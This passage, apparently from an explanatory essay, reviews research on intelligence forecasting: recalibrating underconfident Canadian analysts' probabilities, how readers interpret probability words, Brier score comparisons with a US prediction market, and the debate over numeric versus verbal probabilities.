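Here f is the original probability, t is the corrected one, and a controls the size of the correction. The formula raises the original odds to the power a. Mandel and Barnes tried values of a from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and calibration was best at 2.2. A forecast of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives odds of about 11.2 to 1, or a probability of about 0.92.

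Since the division had no level of 0.92, they also moved each corrected value to the nearest of its nine levels:

| Original forecast | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the formula | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Nearest level | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The mean deviation from perfect calibration fell from 12.7% to 4.2% with the formula, and to 4.6% with the division's own levels. The effect on overall accuracy was smaller, because calibration error made up only 0.016 of the original Brier score of 0.074. The formula doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so discrimination stays the same. The Brier score falls only to about 0.060.

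Using the division's own levels turns every "almost certain" forecast into a claim of certainty. Moving these forecasts from 0.9 to 1 improves the Brier score only if more than 95% of the events happen. It also removes the distinction between events that analysts considered almost certain and those they considered completely certain. Mandel and Barnes themselves argue that overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence in intelligence, which is a reason to hesitate before telling a minister that an event is certain to happen.

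They also chose the exponent and measured the improvement on the same 1,514 forecasts. Because they chose only one number and had so many forecasts, probably little of the improvement was due to chance. The greater danger is that the bias changes when analysts, managers or topics change. Choosing the exponent on the earlier reports and applying it to the later ones would test the correction more fairly. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own records before making their forecasts bolder. For example, a correction this strong could easily have made the forecasts from outside the division overconfident, since their index was only −0.03.

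Even a correction that suits the analysts could mislead readers who already adjust the forecasts themselves. An official who knows that the division is cautious may read its forecast of 0.75 as 0.92. If the division starts reporting 0.92 and the official keeps adjusting in the same way, the official will arrive at about 0.995. Mandel and Barnes therefore say that an organisation would have to tell its readers about the change.

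## What readers take the words to mean

Officials who read in a Canadian report that an event was "likely" did not see that the word stood for a probability of 0.75. Anyone who took it to mean 0.55 had a different forecast in mind from the one that Mandel and Barnes scored in 2014.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how a mismatch of this kind contributed to the Bay of Pigs disaster in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but in their written report they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable and authorised the invasion.

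### The typical reader

In his 2015 study, Mandel tested whether people understand the division's probability terms as the division intended. Students and intelligence analysts assigned numbers to 20 terms, and he took the median answer for each. The medians differed from the lexicon's values by only 0.019 on average. When he rescored the 1,514 forecasts using the medians instead of the analysts' numbers, the Brier score fell from 0.074 to 0.071.

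The analysts were underconfident, so reading their words as probabilities slightly closer to 0 or 1 would have improved the score even if the readers knew nothing the analysts didn't. Moving every forecast 0.019 further from 0.5 would lower the Brier score by about 0.0025, which is most of the slight improvement.

The result shows that Barnes chose sensible numbers for his probability terms. The finding may not apply to ministers and senior officials, who may have come to understand the terms differently after years of reading intelligence.

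Mandel also found that participants distinguished better between the terms in statements about success than in statements about failure. An official might see less difference between "likely" and "unlikely" in a forecast that peace talks will fail than in a forecast that they will succeed. A lexicon that assigns one number to each word does not account for this effect of context.

### What the median hides

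In their later review, Mandel and Irwin report "a substantial cost to accuracy" when readers rely on their own interpretations of the words. This can be reconciled with the 2015 result if readers disagree with one another, because taking a median removes that disagreement.

Suppose three people read that an event is "likely". One takes this to mean 0.55, another 0.75 and the third 0.95. Their Brier scores depend on whether the event occurs:

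| Reading of "likely" | Score if the event occurs | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 0.75 (the median) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.089 | 0.589 |

Whatever happens, the average score is 0.027 worse than the score of the median reading. This follows from a general rule:

average score of the readers = score of their mean reading + variance of their readings

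In this example, the mean and the median are both 0.75, and the variance is 0.027. The third reader does best if the event occurs, but that doesn't compensate for the first reader's larger loss.

If readings of every term varied this much around the numbers Mandel used, the average reader's Brier score would be about 0.098 instead of 0.071. The real loss of accuracy could be smaller, because more than half of the Canadian forecasts were at or near the ends of the scale, where readers probably have less room to disagree. It could also be larger, since *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which interpretations of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Even 0.098 would be a good score, so the forecasts can still be useful when the loss is large compared with the analysts' own errors.

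The median is a fair summary of what a word usually means, but an individual minister can't know whether his or her own reading is close to it.

### Giving readers the lexicon

An obvious remedy is to tell readers what the words mean. According to Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers*, intelligence organisations adopted rules for communicating probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, and virtually all of them chose standard lists of words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, favour lists based on how people interpret the terms. Barnes's lexicon did well by that standard. A well-chosen list brings the average reading close to the intended number, but individual readings may still vary widely.

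Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested a lexicon on 1,202 people from Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's table of terms, in which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. They then read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a range or both. Some of those who read only the word had also seen a version of the table without numbers. All participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

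People who saw the range agreed better with NATO's definitions and distinguished better between low and high probabilities. Adding the word to the range did not help further. Mandel and Irwin conclude that lexicons of this kind are an ineffective way to tell people about probabilities.

The comparison was bound to favour the numbers, since someone who has just read "60% to 90%" only has to pick a number in between. But this is also a practical advantage, because readers who see the numbers don't need to remember a table. A busy official would probably consult the table less than the participants, who had seen it minutes earlier and could look at it again before they answered.

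### Inferring probabilities from whole reports

Readers also have to interpret the text around a probability word, and many forecasts contain no such word. Lehner and colleagues therefore asked people to read whole documents and infer how likely each forecast event was. The researchers extracted 237 events from 14 documents, including two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates and forecasts by the private firms Stratfor and Jane's. The three people who read all the documents agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

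The readers still could not agree on what some sentences meant. One estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The two people who checked the outcome disagreed about whether Turkey had done it.

Stastny and Lehner used the same approach to compare US intelligence reports with the internal prediction market, which ran on points instead of money. They took 99 questions from 41 reports, each representing the consensus of experts from several agencies. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports inferred probabilities from them. On average, these probabilities were 0.416 away from the outcome (0 or 1), while the market's were 0.302 away.

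The traders had newer information, because at least 13 days passed between a report's publication and the posting of its questions. This probably does not explain the market's whole advantage, because the advantage was smallest for the questions with the longest delays and persisted when the readers adjusted their inferences for recent events.

In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) reports Brier scores of 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the inferred probabilities. The reports, as these readers understood them, were no more accurate than answering 0.5 to every question. The Canadian forecasts scored much better, at 0.071, but the wording of the reports is only one possible reason for the difference. Stastny and Lehner thought that their questions were unusually hard. They also turned vague passages into precise questions. In an example they invented to illustrate the method, analysts warn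 in a report that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence", and the question is whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. A reader has to guess what the report implies about an event that the analysts may never have considered.

The market's own score was not impressive either. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events occurred. Someone who gave every event a probability of zero would have had a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly the same as the market's. (The comparison is approximate because Mandel's scores are averages over 258 individual judgments, and some questions had more readers than others.)

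### Whose forecasts were they?

Mandel's main objection is that the study may have measured the readers' beliefs instead of the reports. The readers gave their own forecast on each question just before they read the report, and he doubts that anyone can ignore such a forecast. The correlation between their own forecasts and the ones they attributed to the reports was 0.52.

He also found that the readers' own initial forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, not significantly different from the market's. After reading the reports, they updated their forecasts, which then scored 0.150. Because individuals working alone did about as well as the market, it was hard to credit the "wisdom of crowds" with the market's apparent success.

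Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answer that some correlation is inevitable when two sets of forecasts concern the same events. For example, if someone predicts Toronto's average temperature for each month of the coming year and then copies a weather website's predictions for the same months, the two sets will be highly correlated because summer is warmer than winter, even though the person's own views did not influence the copying.

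To allow for this, they correlated each reader's inferred probabilities with the other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have biased that reader. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 for a reader's own forecasts. They estimate very roughly that bias accounts for 12% of the variance in the inferred probabilities, which is the difference between the squares of the two correlations.

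This is a good answer to the argument from the 0.52 correlation, which clearly exaggerates the bias. But the 12% figure is uncertain, since some pairs of readers had only 15 to 35 questions in common. The reply also doesn't explain why a crowd should be credited when the readers did equally well on their own.

Lehner and Stastny also argue that they never tried to recover what the report writers had in mind. They measured the accuracy of the reports as readers understood them, because a writer who uses "fair chance" may not have a number in mind. If readers' prior beliefs affect their understanding, that may be one reason the reports did worse.

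On this view, disagreements between readers are evidence about the reports. Readers' inferences differed by 0.5 or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered. By the rule above, a gap of 0.5 between two readers adds 0.0625 to the average reader's Brier score, which is almost as much as the entire Brier score of the Canadian forecasts.

Bad forecasts can be distinguished from bad communication in the Canadian data, where analysts recorded their numbers, but not in the US study, where nobody recorded what the authors meant. Mandel proposes a trial that would make this distinction possible for US analysts. Analysts and the market would answer identical questions, with some analysts using the approved US terms and others using numbers from the start.

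### The objection from false precision

Mandel and Irwin recommend that intelligence organisations put numeric probabilities in their forecasts. The usual objection is that numbers suggest a precision the analysis lacks. Friedman and colleagues quote a leading intelligence textbook by Lowenthal, who warns of "a degree of precision that does not exist" and asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007 for using words instead of numbers.

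A numerical probability need not be precise. Mandel and Irwin used ranges in their experiment, and an analyst who is unsure whether the chance is 60% or 80% can write "60% to 80%". The word "likely" is vague too, but readers can't tell from it how vague the analyst meant to be, and each of them may settle on a different number.

Ranges have a drawback, however. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) examined how well people combine several probabilities, as an official might have to do with forecasts from different sources. People calculated more accurately with exact numbers than with words, but ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" were no better than words. An organisation could give both a best estimate and a range, though neither experiment tested that format.

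Friedman and colleagues tested whether the precision of numeric forecasts is false. They rounded 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people in the US forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015, to match common ways of expressing uncertainty in words. Phrases such as "we judge" divide the probability scale into two parts, since they imply little more than that something is probably true. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and the standard US lists of probability words divide it into seven.

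Rounding the forecasts consistently made them less accurate, even with the seven categories that US analysts are supposed to use. It could have improved them, because it pulls extreme probabilities back towards the middle and so reduces the errors of overconfident forecasters. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule. On average, then, distinctions finer than the words allow contained real information. The forecasters were mostly outside government and answered precisely worded questions, so intelligence analysts might not do equally well on the questions they normally face.

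Rounding probably matters less than disagreement between readers. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly over the scale, rounding to the middle of seven equal categories would add about 0.002 to the Brier score, and rounding to the middle of two would add about 0.021. For the three readers of "likely", the increase was 0.027. Publishing the Canadian division's numbers would therefore have removed what may be the larger problem, even though its analysts could choose from only nine levels.

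Lehner and Stastny report that analysts they spoke with also fear readers will mistake a numeric probability for the result of a formal statistical analysis. Mandel and Irwin's experiment does not settle this, because it tested whether people understood which probability the analyst meant, not how much they trusted it. A report could state that the number is a judgment, but it is unclear whether officials would notice.

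People may also prefer words for less respectable reasons. Mandel and Irwin cite studies in which people on average preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. They also cite an earlier suggestion that forecasters like words because they are harder to check. But numbers alone would not make every forecast checkable. "A 70% chance that Turkey will eliminate the safe haven" is impossible to score if nobody can agree on what counts as eliminating it.

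### Keeping score

Mandel and Irwin also recommend that organisations track the accuracy of their forecasts, to hold themselves accountable and to learn. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, published by the research organisation MITRE, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman describe resistance to this in the US intelligence community, where many people prefer to evaluate analysis through critical review. These people argue that poor analysis can produce an accurate forecast, so evaluators should ask whether the judgment was good given the facts available at the time.

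An analyst who gives an event a 10% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens. Over hundreds of forecasts, however, luck tends to even out, and comparing them with outcomes can reveal biases that a review of the reasoning would probably miss.

The US prediction market, which has since closed, kept such a record for its own forecasts because it had to establish the outcome of every question. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the market had almost no influence on intelligence reports. According to their interviews, analysts cited forecasts from the market and a related research programme in about two finished reports a year.
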